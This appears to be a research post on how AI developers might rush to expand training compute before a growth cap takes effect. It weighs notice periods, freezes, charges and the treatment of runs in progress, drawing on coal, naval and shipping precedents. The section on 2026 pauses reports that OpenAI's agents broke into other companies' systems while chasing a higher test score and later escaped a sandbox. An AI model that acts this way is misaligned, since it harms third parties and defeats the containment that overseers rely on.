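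Di Maria and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak response. Most plants already ran close to full capacity, and most of their coal came under contracts that averaged about ten years. Four years was too short to justify expanding old plants nearing retirement. The law also based allowances on fuel use in 1985–87, so a plant could not earn more by burning extra coal in 1992.

### What makes a rush large

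The effect of a notice period depends on how long the activity takes. A landowner can drain a wetland in weeks, so a few months' warning was plenty in North Carolina. For new coal capacity, even four years was not enough to make building worthwhile. A very long notice period doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally larger rush, because people tend to wait until near the end. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, a company that buys its extra truck earlier than everyone else earns less from it. AI developers that already had the chips could start a training run within an ordinary legislative timetable.

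The benefit of rushing also has to last beyond the start date. A truck keeps running and the results of a warhead test remain useful, but power plants couldn't store much electricity to sell after 1995. A trained model also lasts, because a developer can copy it, serve customers with it and use it to help build its successor without repeating the training. Rivals' progress would make it less valuable, and restricting the use of models trained during the notice period would further weaken the incentive to rush.

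Spare capacity limits how much anyone can do in the time available. Work Truck expected the 2006 rush to be milder than it might have been because factories were already working close to capacity, and Truckinginfo reported that large fleets did more early buying than small ones. Extra spending can raise this limit, as the American and British test programmes show. An AI developer could shift chips from serving customers to training, or stockpile chips before the rule began.

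A credible start date makes early action less risky, but people will act on a possibility if they lose little by doing so. Some owners cut their trees even though the woodpeckers might never have come. Many developers would want to train a larger model soon anyway, so they might lose little by bringing the run forward. An uncertain date could therefore still cause a rush, and every postponement would give developers more time to act.

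These conditions suggest that an announced AI cap could cause a substantial rush, probably more like the truck and nuclear cases than the power plant case. This is an inference from other fields, and it depends heavily on how much unused computing power developers can find.

### Starting the rule immediately

A regulator could remove the notice period by making the rule take effect on the day it is announced. US agencies can't normally do this, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires them to publish a proposal, invite comments and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule, unless they show good cause for skipping these steps.

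A legislature can make a law take effect as soon as it passes, but it usually debates the bill in public first, which gives developers time to act before the law starts. North Carolina's landowners, for example, rushed to act as soon as regulators published a proposal. To surprise developers completely, a government would have to write the rule in secret.

Secrecy rules out consultation, which would be a particular loss for AI because capabilities compute is so hard to define. Developers and outside researchers could not point out that a definition accidentally banned safety experiments or missed a common way of improving models. But consultation can also weaken a limit, as it did when Graves and his colleagues used the negotiating period to get a looser one.

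As a compromise, the government could set a simple emergency ceiling that covers only the largest training runs and expires after six months. It could consult on the permanent rule in the meantime. The ceiling's narrow scope and short duration would reduce the damage from a bad definition, though developers could still rush to train models just below it.

### Freezing activity in the meantime

An interim freeze stops people from expanding while the government works out the final rule. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought a moratorium on nuclear tests above a certain size could be useful if both sides clearly had the will and the means to reach a treaty quickly. In 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980) advised against an unverified or unilateral moratorium and wanted testing to continue during negotiations on a complete ban.

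Their caution had some basis in experience. The United States expected the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium to last one year, but it continued until 1961. According to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, the Soviets then resumed testing with an intensive, well-planned series. The American programme had declined so much that it needed well over a year to carry out a significant development test. A freeze can therefore favour whoever prepares best for its end. AI developers could likewise collect data, design models and install chips during a freeze, then start several large training runs on the day it ended.

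A freeze needs legal authority before the main law exists, and announcing it in advance will cause a rush to beat it. It also stops useful work along with work done only to beat the deadline. Holding each developer to its current use would create a firm-specific baseline, even if the final cap had none. A common ceiling avoids that problem, but the regulator would have to decide how to treat projects already begun.

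The proposal for five tests a year above the limit suggests a less drastic version, in which a regulator could allow a fixed number of large runs before the cap starts and choose among applications. Developers could finish their most important work, but they would probably apply for more runs than they needed, and the regulator would have to judge the applications before it had much experience.

### Counting early use against later allowances

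With retroactive counting, a developer may use as much compute as it likes before the cap starts, but the regulator subtracts any use above a set level from the developer's later allowances. In the opening example, the developer that ran 60 extra units in December would have 40 units for the following year instead of 100. It would still get its model earlier, so the deduction might need to be somewhat larger than 60 to remove the advantage.

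This measure goes further than a control date, which only stops new use from increasing a developer's allowance. A major advantage is that consultation can continue, because developers no longer gain extra training from delay. The regulator can also use the same reference level for every developer to avoid rewarding past use.

The deduction is legally harder to impose than a control date. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that US agencies generally can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly authorised them, so lawmakers would have to write the deduction into the statute. An early public warning would make it fairer, but developers would discount the warning because the deduction might never become law. If they thought it had a 50% chance of passing, 60 extra units would reduce their expected allowance by only 30 units.

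The regulator also needs reliable records from the day of the warning, before developers have any duty to keep them. Developers may also doubt that a very large deduction would be enforced. A developer that used 250 extra units would owe two and a half years of allowances, and a government might forgive the debt to avoid shutting down a major company's training. Developers that expected forgiveness would have little reason to limit their use before the cap starts.

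### Charging for early use

A charge lets developers decide which early work is worth paying for. In the earlier dollar example, permission to use one more unit under the cap was worth $400,000 after costs, so a charge of about that much on each unit above a reference level would remove the profit from moving a marginal job earlier. If early use also raised the developer's baseline, the charge would have to cover that gain too, another $600,000.

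Unlike a freeze, a charge lets an urgent project go ahead if it is worth far more than the average. But the richest developers could also pay for the runs that worry the regulator most. The regulator would have to partly guess the rate, because allowances don't have a market price yet.

In the United States, Congress would have to pass the charge, and developers would rush to act before it took effect unless it applied from an earlier date. Courts have allowed Congress to backdate some tax changes. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld one that reached back slightly more than a year. But passing the charge quickly would leave little time to consult on its rate and definitions, although consultation on the cap itself could continue.

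### Avoiding a sudden change

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend reducing the incentive to rush by phasing in a new standard or rewarding early compliance. An AI cap could let compute triple in its first year, double in its second and grow by 50% a year after that. Developers would gain less by beating the first deadline, and the regulator would have time to correct mistakes. But the phase-in would also allow two years of faster growth, which might be worse than the rush if AI is advancing dangerously quickly.

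Under the Acid Rain Program, plants that had to submit compliance plans moved to cleaner coal sooner, although the states that required plans may have differed in other ways. As a less burdensome addition, a law could similarly require developers to file their training plans when the notice period begins and explain any large departure from them. Developers could still rush, but the regulator would see it in time to impose a deduction or a charge. Developers would have a reason to inflate their first plans, so the filings should never determine anyone's allowance.

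## Estimating how far AI developers could expand before a cap

The more notice a developer gets of a cap, the more extra training it can fit in beforehand. With three months' notice, it can do little more than move chips it already has from other work to training. With a year, it can also rent capacity, and with three years it can order chips and build data centres.

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each large developer has. Its unit is the H100 equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. These are the middle estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with the range it considers 90% likely:

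| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7 times |

These companies increased their compute roughly fourfold or more in a year when nobody expected a cap. An increase before a cap is therefore a rush only if it exceeds the growth they had already planned.

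### Moving chips within three months

In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, capabilities work takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. Using the idle compute for capabilities work would raise capabilities compute by 11%. If the company also stopped serving customers and used that compute for capabilities work, capabilities compute would reach (64 + 19 + 7)/64, or about 1.4 times its starting level.

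A real company would probably manage less, since only some of its idle chips are usable. Cloud companies also run some of the customer compute, using it to sell access to a developer's models through their own services. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. It made up about 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025.

Turning customers away is also expensive. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, three months without customers would cost it about $11 billion in revenue, and many of those customers would not come back.

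Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities compute includes customer sessions that the developer trains on. If its contracts with customers allowed it, a developer could start training on all of their sessions and raise its capabilities compute by a quarter or more while still serving every customer.

The 1.4 figure also depends on how the company initially divides its compute. OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on research and development in 2025, so moving the rest there would have doubled its research compute. Google and Meta have larger reserves, because their AI labs use only part of the parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's working AI chips and that Meta's lab uses 52% of Meta's, though both figures involve a lot of guesswork. Google could in principle double DeepMind's compute without buying any chips, but it would have to take capacity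 from its advertising systems and from cloud customers, including Anthropic.

Three months of extra compute use can raise a baseline averaged over three years much more if the developer has been growing quickly. With steady use, running at 1.4 times the normal level for the last three months raises the average by only 3.4%. But if a developer's use has been growing fourfold a year, those months account for 30% of its three-year total, so the same proportional increase raises its baseline by 12%.

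### Why the largest training run is easier to inflate

A developer has much more room to expand its largest training run than its capabilities compute, because one run uses only a small part of its research compute. This is a drawback of basing the cap on the largest run, which a regulator might prefer because it is easier to define.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The share spent on final training runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market.

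If OpenAI had put half of its 2024 research compute into one training run, that run would have been at least five times as large as the final run of any model it released. The true multiple is higher because the 9.6% that went to final runs covers several models. Epoch AI cautions that it measured spending, and that experiments perform fewer operations per chip than final runs do. This matters little here because the comparison is between two final runs.

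In three months, OpenAI could have made the run about 2.6 times as large by using all its research compute, assuming it used compute at a steady rate over the year. If its fleet was instead growing fourfold a year, it could have made the run about four times as large in the last three months of the year.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that much work in ten days to three weeks. Even a record run is therefore small compared with a year of a leading developer's compute. OpenAI couldn't actually have used its whole fleet for one run, because training needs chips that exchange data very quickly and OpenAI's are spread over many sites.

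A developer trying to build a good model would also need experiments to find out what works at the larger scale. One that only wanted a higher baseline could skip them and train for longer on text the model had already seen, which adds operations even if the model learns almost nothing.

The next table shows how much sooner an inflated baseline would let a developer reach any given level of compute, if the cap allowed growth of 50% a year:

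| What the baseline measures | What the developer does | Rise in baseline | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year average of capabilities compute, steady use | 1.4 times normal use in the last three months | 3.4% | 1 month |
| The same, with use growing fourfold a year | 1.4 times normal use in the last three months | 12% | 3.4 months |
| One-year total of capabilities compute, growing fourfold a year | 1.4 times normal use in the last three months | 16% | 4.4 months |
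| Largest training run | Half a year's research budget in one run instead of a tenth of a year's | 5 times | 4 years |

A regulator that chose the largest run for its simplicity could give away years of permitted growth, unless the window had already closed.

### Renting within a year

Companies other than the largest AI developers have many AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of them.

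In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. This one deal was equivalent to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet a few months earlier. If Larsen and Dean's company rented a quarter more chips and used them all for capabilities, it would raise its capabilities compute by 39% without reducing the compute that serves its customers.

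Renting also looks cheaper than turning customers away. Renting 300,000 H100 equivalents for three months would cost about $1.3 billion at $2 an hour each, which is somewhat above the prices Epoch AI found in 2025. Anthropic is paying far more for the Memphis deal, which includes part of a second data centre and could cost up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what the company spent on compute in 2025.

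Spare capacity is getting harder to find. By May 2026, GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it was growing three- to fourfold. A cloud company with customers waiting has little reason to rent out chips for only a few months, and a developer that signs for several years will be paying for chips the cap may stop it from using.

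Developers' fleets are also growing, so a deal of the same size expands them by a smaller percentage each year. If Anthropic's compute quadrupled in 2026, expanding it by another 25% through rentals would take more than a million H100 equivalents.

Renting from a rival also adds nothing to the industry's total. Anthropic gained Colossus 1 and xAI gave it up, so if a cap set a separate baseline for each firm, Anthropic's would rise and xAI's would fall. The total would rise only if the chips came from a company outside the cap or had been idle.

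### Building within three years

Developers that already have a building and a power supply can expand quickly. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100 equivalents in early September 2024 to 200,000 in mid-February 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Installation is a small part of the wait for new capacity. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware working in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

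OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI interprets this as another fourfold rise in computing power.

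A coming cap probably could not make AI developers build much faster, because they depend on the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. A developer that wants more than its planned share has to outbid another buyer.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough upper limit on how far developers could expand before a cap. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, after three years theirs would have grown 64-fold and the world's 27-fold. Even if the two companies had acquired every AI chip on Earth by then, they would have only two to three times as much compute as they would have had anyway.

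Over three years, ordinary growth matters more than any rush to expand before the cap. A developer that grew fourfold a year for three years before its cap began would have 64 times its starting compute, while a cap of 50% a year starting immediately would have limited it to 3.4 times. A long notice period would therefore greatly weaken the cap, even if no developer sped up in anticipation of it.

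### Chip purchases before US export controls

The closest direct evidence of how AI developers would act before a cap comes from Chinese companies, which bought chips when they expected the United States to stop selling them.

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version that complied with the rules by having slower links between chips. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter rules. About 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, were due that year, and the other $4 billion of chips in 2024. The government extended its controls to the A800 in October 2023, before the $4 billion of chips were due.

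The 100,000 A800s, divided among four companies, are equivalent to about 32,000 H100s, roughly a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

The pattern repeated in 2025 with the H20, another chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. In April, the US government began requiring a licence to export them. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction in the quarter to late April, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips.

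Besides fearing new controls, many companies wanted chips to run a very popular model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released in January 2025. But the orders still suggest that AI companies will commit billions of dollars when a rule is only rumoured, and that supply limits a rush, since the companies ordered more than three times as much as Nvidia sold in roughly the same period.

After buying chips, the buyer still has to find power and space, install and connect the chips, prepare the data and run the training for weeks or months. Chips sitting in storage would add nothing to a baseline based on compute used.

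The reason to hurry is also different. Export controls limited purchases, so a company that bought chips in time could keep using them for years, whereas a growth cap would limit the use of chips, including those bought early. The Chinese purchases are therefore good evidence that AI companies act in anticipation of rules, but much weaker evidence of how much extra training they would do before a cap.

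### Pauses without a cap

In 2026, two of the leading developers slowed down when no law required it, which is the opposite of a rush.

OpenAI was the first developer to pause training. In July, its agents broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In mid-August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety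 framework as a reason for the pause.

OpenAI's security improvements were not enough. In late September, it paused training again after agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI later said that it had stopped both training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

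Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks for time to improve security and alignment, though no incident had preceded the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. In the comments, one reader asks, without evidence, whether the company had reached a natural gap between two models. Another replies, also without evidence, that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

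Even a sincere delay may slow progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The chips meant for pretraining can run experiments in the meantime. If they do, the delay would barely change a baseline that counts all capabilities compute.

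If a developer's largest run set its baseline, moving that run by a few weeks could change the baseline a lot. Moving a big run from November 2026 to January 2027 would hurt Anthropic if a law later used 2026 as the baseline year and help it if the law used 2027. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its dates for this reason.

These pauses are evidence against the view that developers will always train as much as they can. Both companies accepted some loss for the sake of safety or their reputations, and a developer that has just lost control of its agents may be unable to rush. But no cap had a start date at the time, and no bill had tied later allowances to 2026 compute. In the earlier formula, *p* was close to zero, so neither company gave up much of a future allowance by stopping. OpenAI also argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, which suggests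 that it doubts such restraint would last without them. I expect some developers would hold back before a cap and others would rush, but the pauses don't show how many would do each.

### Whether a rush would make AI more dangerous

A rush to expand before a cap would arguably increase risk. A developer racing a deadline has less time to test a model or secure the computers it runs on, and it may take staff and chips from safety research. It also ends up with a more capable model sooner than it otherwise would, which is the opposite of the slowdown Amodei called for.

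OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. Its agents escaped a second time about two months after the first breach, despite a pause and new security measures, so more time does not guarantee a fix, and less time would probably have been worse. But both incidents happened under ordinary competition, so while they show that frontier training and testing can be dangerous, they don't show that hurrying makes an accident more likely. Nobody has compared rushed training runs with unhurried ones.

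Developers would gain little by moving chips from safety work to capabilities work. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, research that doesn't advance capabilities takes 4% of compute, and the programs that check for misuse take another 4%. Moving all of this to capabilities work would increase capabilities compute by only 12.5%. A rule that protected safety compute during the notice period would therefore constrain developers only slightly, but it would not address staff fatigue or skipped tests.

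Some of the extra activity would also be harmless at the time. Rerunning an old training job to raise a baseline wastes electricity but produces nothing new. Bringing a single run forward by six weeks might not matter much either, if Lifland's estimate applies in both directions. In such cases, most of the harm comes later, because the developer keeps a larger allowance for as long as the cap lasts.

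## Deciding how to treat training runs already under way

Some developers will be in the middle of a training run when the cap begins, however short the notice period is. The regulator has to decide whether they may finish the run, and whether the rest of it counts against their allowance.

Suppose a run needs 120 units of compute, and the developer has used 60 of them by the day the cap starts. Apart from this run, it averaged 100 units a year over a three-year baseline window. With growth of 50% a year, it may therefore use 150 units in the first year and 759 in the fifth. The regulator could exempt the rest of the run, count the run in the baseline, charge it against the first allowance, or stop it:

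| Treatment of the run | Left for other work in year 1 | Total used in year 1 | Allowance in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the remaining 60 units | 150 | 210 | 759 |
| Count the first 60 units in the baseline | 120 | 180 | 911 |
| Charge the remaining 60 units | 90 | 150 | 759 |
| Charge all 120 units | 30 | 90 | 759 |
| Stop the run | 150 | 150 | 759 |

Exempting the run gives the developer 60 extra units once. Counting it in the baseline gives the developer less in the first year but far more over time. The baseline rises by 20 units, which adds 396 units to the developer's allowances over five years, more than three times the size of the whole run. The Montreal Protocol similarly let countries count unfinished factories in their baselines, but it limited how much a country could gain.

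Stopping the run in this example wastes the first 60 units of compute and saves none, because the developer can use the same 150 units for something else. Stopping it makes sense if the regulator thinks the finished model would be dangerous, or if the run would break a separate limit on the size of a single run. The regulator would also have to prevent the developer from resuming later from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

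In the earlier dollar example, a unit cost $1 million to run, and permission to use one more unit was worth $400,000 after costs. If the regulator counts the remaining 60 units against the developer's cap, finishing the run costs the developer $60 million in computing and $24 million in other work it has to give up. It will finish if the completed model is worth more than $84 million.

If the regulator charges all 120 units, the wording of the rule can determine whether the developer finishes the run. Suppose the model would be worth $100 million. If the regulator deducts the first 60 units only when the developer finishes, finishing costs $108 million instead of $84 million, and the developer abandons the run. If the regulator deducts them either way, finishing still costs $84 million, and the developer continues.

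### Reliance and sunk costs

The usual case for an exemption is that the developer spent $60 million in good faith when the run was legal. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow has attacked this kind of argument since *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), and in *Transition Policy* (2003) he calls the appeal to reliance circular. Investors can expect protection only if governments normally protect existing investments, so their expectations can't settle whether protection is the better policy.

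Kaplow compares legal change to flooding. People who expect the government to cover their flood losses will build too much on flood plains. In the same way, a company that expects an exemption will invest too much in something the government may soon restrict. A developer that expects the rest of its run to count against its allowance will think harder about starting a long run just before a cap takes effect, which is what the regulator wants.

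The exemption makes this problem worse because it gives the largest benefit to the developer with the weakest claim to have relied on the old rules. It is worth $24 million (60 × $400,000) for the half-finished run, but almost $48 million for a run that has used only one of its 120 units.

An exemption can also leave existing companies better off than they were before the rule. Kaplow gives the example of a ban that applies only to new manufacturers, which protects existing ones from competition. Under a growth cap, a developer with an exempt run could release a model that a newcomer didn't have enough allowance to match.

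If a government does want to reduce companies' losses from a new rule, Kaplow prefers compensation to an exemption, because compensation at least lets the harmful activity stop. An exemption is better than delaying the rule for everyone, since a delay also lets companies start new projects. But all of this assumes that the new rule is good and that companies can foresee how the government will treat them. If the cap accidentally covered harmless research, exemptions would limit the damage.

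Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, is more sympathetic to exemptions. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to comply with the law, and a cheaper and better one is now available. A new factory should install the better scrubber. But the old factory would bear the cost of replacement and gain only the improvement over its existing scrubber, so it may be best to let it keep the one it has.

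Only part of this reasoning carries over to training. A developer would lose something by abandoning a half-finished run, as a firm would by scrapping its old scrubber. But the old scrubber already removes some pollution, whereas the first half of a training run does nothing to make the second half safer. Shavell's argument would be stronger for a developer that had built expensive safeguards to meet an earlier rule and now had to replace them with slightly better ones.

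Shavell also limits the argument to rules that require a particular standard. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will itself weigh the costs and benefits of changing, so it needs no exemption. Counting the run against the developer's allowance has some of the same advantage. The regulator doesn't have to judge whether the run is worth finishing, because the developer has to give up other training to finish it.

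### Old power plants that kept running

An exemption with no end date can last for decades. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing power plants from the standards for new ones. Almost four decades later, according to Shavell, many of the exempt plants were still operating and produced most of the air pollution from power generation.

*Grandfathering Coal* (2016), which presents a history by the lawyers Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, attributes the exemption to the political bargaining that produced the Act. An AI bill might also need the votes of legislators who don't want to shut down a local company's biggest project.

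But Nash and Revesz (2007) argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants running longer than they would have with no environmental regulation at all. Owners had to pay for modern pollution controls on a new plant, so an old one that might otherwise have closed became worth keeping.

New Source Review, the programme that decides when a changed plant must meet the newer standards, was supposed to limit this advantage. Owners lost the exemption if they made a major modification that significantly increased emissions, but kept it if they did only routine maintenance. Companies and regulators spent years in court over the distinction. From 2002, the Bush administration let owners modernise more without losing the exemption and argued that this would help the environment. Nash and Revesz reply that the policy encouraged some useful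 modernisation but discouraged other modernisation that would otherwise have happened.

Any threshold for losing an exemption creates a further problem. In Shavell's model, owners lose the exemption if they spend more than a certain amount on modifications, so some who would have spent a little more stop exactly at the threshold.

Training runs raise the same question. Restarting a run from a checkpoint after a computer fails is clearly routine, but a developer that doubles the training text or adds months of reinforcement learning has arguably begun a new project. A run normally ends within months, so an exemption should do less damage than it did for power plants, but only if the developer can't keep extending the run. The simplest protection is to fix the exempt run's total compute and end date in advance.

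### The battleship *Mutsu*

Even a nearly finished project can be difficult to exempt if rivals have to agree. At the Washington naval conference, which opened on November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building battleships for ten years and scrap those under construction. He counted the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as launched but not finished, and included it among the ships to be scrapped.

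Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, objecting that its navy had commissioned the ship on October 24, less than three weeks earlier. The ship was also popular at home, where schoolchildren had donated money towards it.

The other navies wanted something in return, and the treaty of February 1922 gave it to them:

| Country | What it gained | What it agreed to scrap in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Kept the *Mutsu* | The older *Settsu* |
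| United States | Finished the *Colorado* and *West Virginia* | The older *Delaware* and *North Dakota* |
| Britain | Could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons, which became the *Nelson* and *Rodney* | Four older battleships |

Hughes's plan would have left the three navies with a total of two battleships carrying 16-inch guns, but the compromise left them with seven. The exchange kept the balance between the countries roughly equal but replaced old ships with much more powerful ones.

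Whether a ship was kept did not depend on how much of it had been built. The United States scrapped the *Washington*, a sister ship of the *Colorado*, when it was about three-quarters complete, while Britain was allowed to build two ships it had not begun. If a regulator exempted one AI developer's nearly finished run, rivals without a run in progress could similarly ask for extra allowances. The exemption would then lead to much more additional compute than was left in that one run.

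### Ships with old keels

Shipbuilders found a cheaper way to have a project under way before a deadline. International rules require ships that sail in certain coastal waters to have engines that emit much less nitrogen oxide. Off North America, the rule covers ships "constructed" on or after January 1, 2016. A ship counts as constructed on the day the yard lays its keel, the first part of the hull, or reaches a similar stage, so a yard could keep a ship outside the rule by laying its keel before that date.

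Laying a keel takes far less work than building a ship. The trade publication MarineLink reported that many yards in East Asia made keel sections for stock and had them certified as built before 2016. The yards could then use those sections for ships ordered later.

The United States' *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023) shows the effect in the keel dates of 9,518 ships that entered American ports in 2021. Of these, 535 had keels laid in 2014, 2,150 in 2015, and only eight in 2016. Of the 532 ships finished in 2017, 529 had keels at least two years old.

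These figures probably exaggerate the worldwide pattern. Ships with later keels and ordinary engines can't legally operate in these waters, so their owners would have sent them elsewhere. A 2014 rule change also let ships built without the cleaner engines use any control areas that governments created later, which gave owners less reason to install those engines. But neither point easily explains why four times as many ships had keels from 2015 as from 2014.

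The exemption also had no completion deadline. In *Perceived shortcomings of regulation 13 of MARPOL Annex VI* (2024), Belgium, Canada, Denmark and five other governments complained that yards were still building ships on 2015 keels in 2022 and later. They saw a similar effect with keels from 2020, the last year before the rule began in the Baltic and North Seas.

Under a second rule, every ship in the North American zone, whatever its age, had to use fuel with very little sulphur from 2015. In one study that the American assessment cites, particle pollution from heavy ship fuel fell by an average of 79% at the monitoring sites. The assessment found that the nitrogen-oxide rule, by contrast, was not reducing shipping's contribution to US emissions. This is partly because the emission controls on many of the cleaner engines switch off at low speed. Changing fuel is also much easier than replacing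 an engine, so there was a better case for exempting old ships from the nitrogen-oxide rule.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has since adopted a stricter definition for the Norwegian Sea. Under the text published by the IMO (2026), a ship must comply if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The owner placed the building contract on or after March 1, 2026.
- There is no building contract, and the yard laid the keel on or after September 1, 2026.
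- The yard delivers the ship on or after March 1, 2030.

*New ECAS for the Canadian Arctic, Norwegian Sea and North-East Atlantic Ocean*, by the ship certifier DNV, explains that owners can no longer avoid the rule by laying the keel early. They could still have signed contracts early, because governments adopted the text in October 2024, 17 months before the contract deadline. But a ship delivered in 2030 or later would have to comply whenever its contract was signed. Governments chose the same approach for the North-East Atlantic, with a contract date in 2027 and a delivery date in 2031, though the Canadian Arctic zone still uses only the keel date.

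### Wind and solar projects before July 2026

American wind and solar developers faced a similar deadline. Under a tax law that President Trump signed in 2025, they had to begin construction by July 4, 2026 to keep tax credits worth at least 30% of a project's cost. A project that began later could get the credits only if it was operating by the end of 2027.

For years, a developer could prove that it had begun construction by spending 5% of the project's cost, for example on equipment that it stored in a warehouse, or by starting significant physical work. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent developers from artificially speeding up their eligibility. According to Holland & Knight's *Beginning of construction for solar and wind facilities*, the order called for restricting broad exemptions unless developers had built "a substantial portion" of the facility.

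The tax authority, the IRS, tightened the test in August 2025 by abolishing the 5% option except for solar projects of up to 1.5 megawatts. It kept the option based on physical work. Orrick's *IRS Issues Guidance on Beginning of Construction for Wind and Solar Facilities* (2025) explains that this option depends on the nature of the work, not its amount or cost. Work in a factory could count as well as work on the site, if it took place under a binding contract. A developer could therefore still qualify long before building a substantial part of the project.

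Many developers rushed to qualify for US clean energy tax credits before the cutoff. By late June 2026, they had effectively secured credits for more than 200 gigawatts of solar projects, nearly as much as the existing US solar fleet, according to Groom (2026), in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*. Developers were still looking for customers for many of these projects. Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026) reported that wind turbine orders from April to June were the highest in three years. Electricity demand from AI data centres was growing at the same time, so the deadline doesn't explain all of this activity.

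The main difference from the ships is that these projects have to be finished by a deadline, which EY (2025) gives as the end of 2030 for projects that began in 2026 before the cut-off. A developer could start work on a project without a buyer, but it couldn't use that early start ten years later.

The rules were also still uncertain in early June 2026, when a federal court struck down the IRS guidance less than four weeks before the deadline. Lawyers quoted in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026) expected the ruling to have little effect because so little time was left. An AI regulator that planned to fix a loose definition of "begun" after developers started using it could also act too late to have much effect.

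### Europe's later date for older models

The EU AI Act avoids the question of when training began by using the release date. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had duties such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks. Article 111 gives companies until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2, 2025.

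The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would have postponed other parts of the Act but left this date alone.

In theory, a company could gain two years by releasing a model one day earlier, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so the advantage was closer to one year. The duties also don't limit how much compute a developer may use, so an early release is less valuable than it would be under a growth cap.

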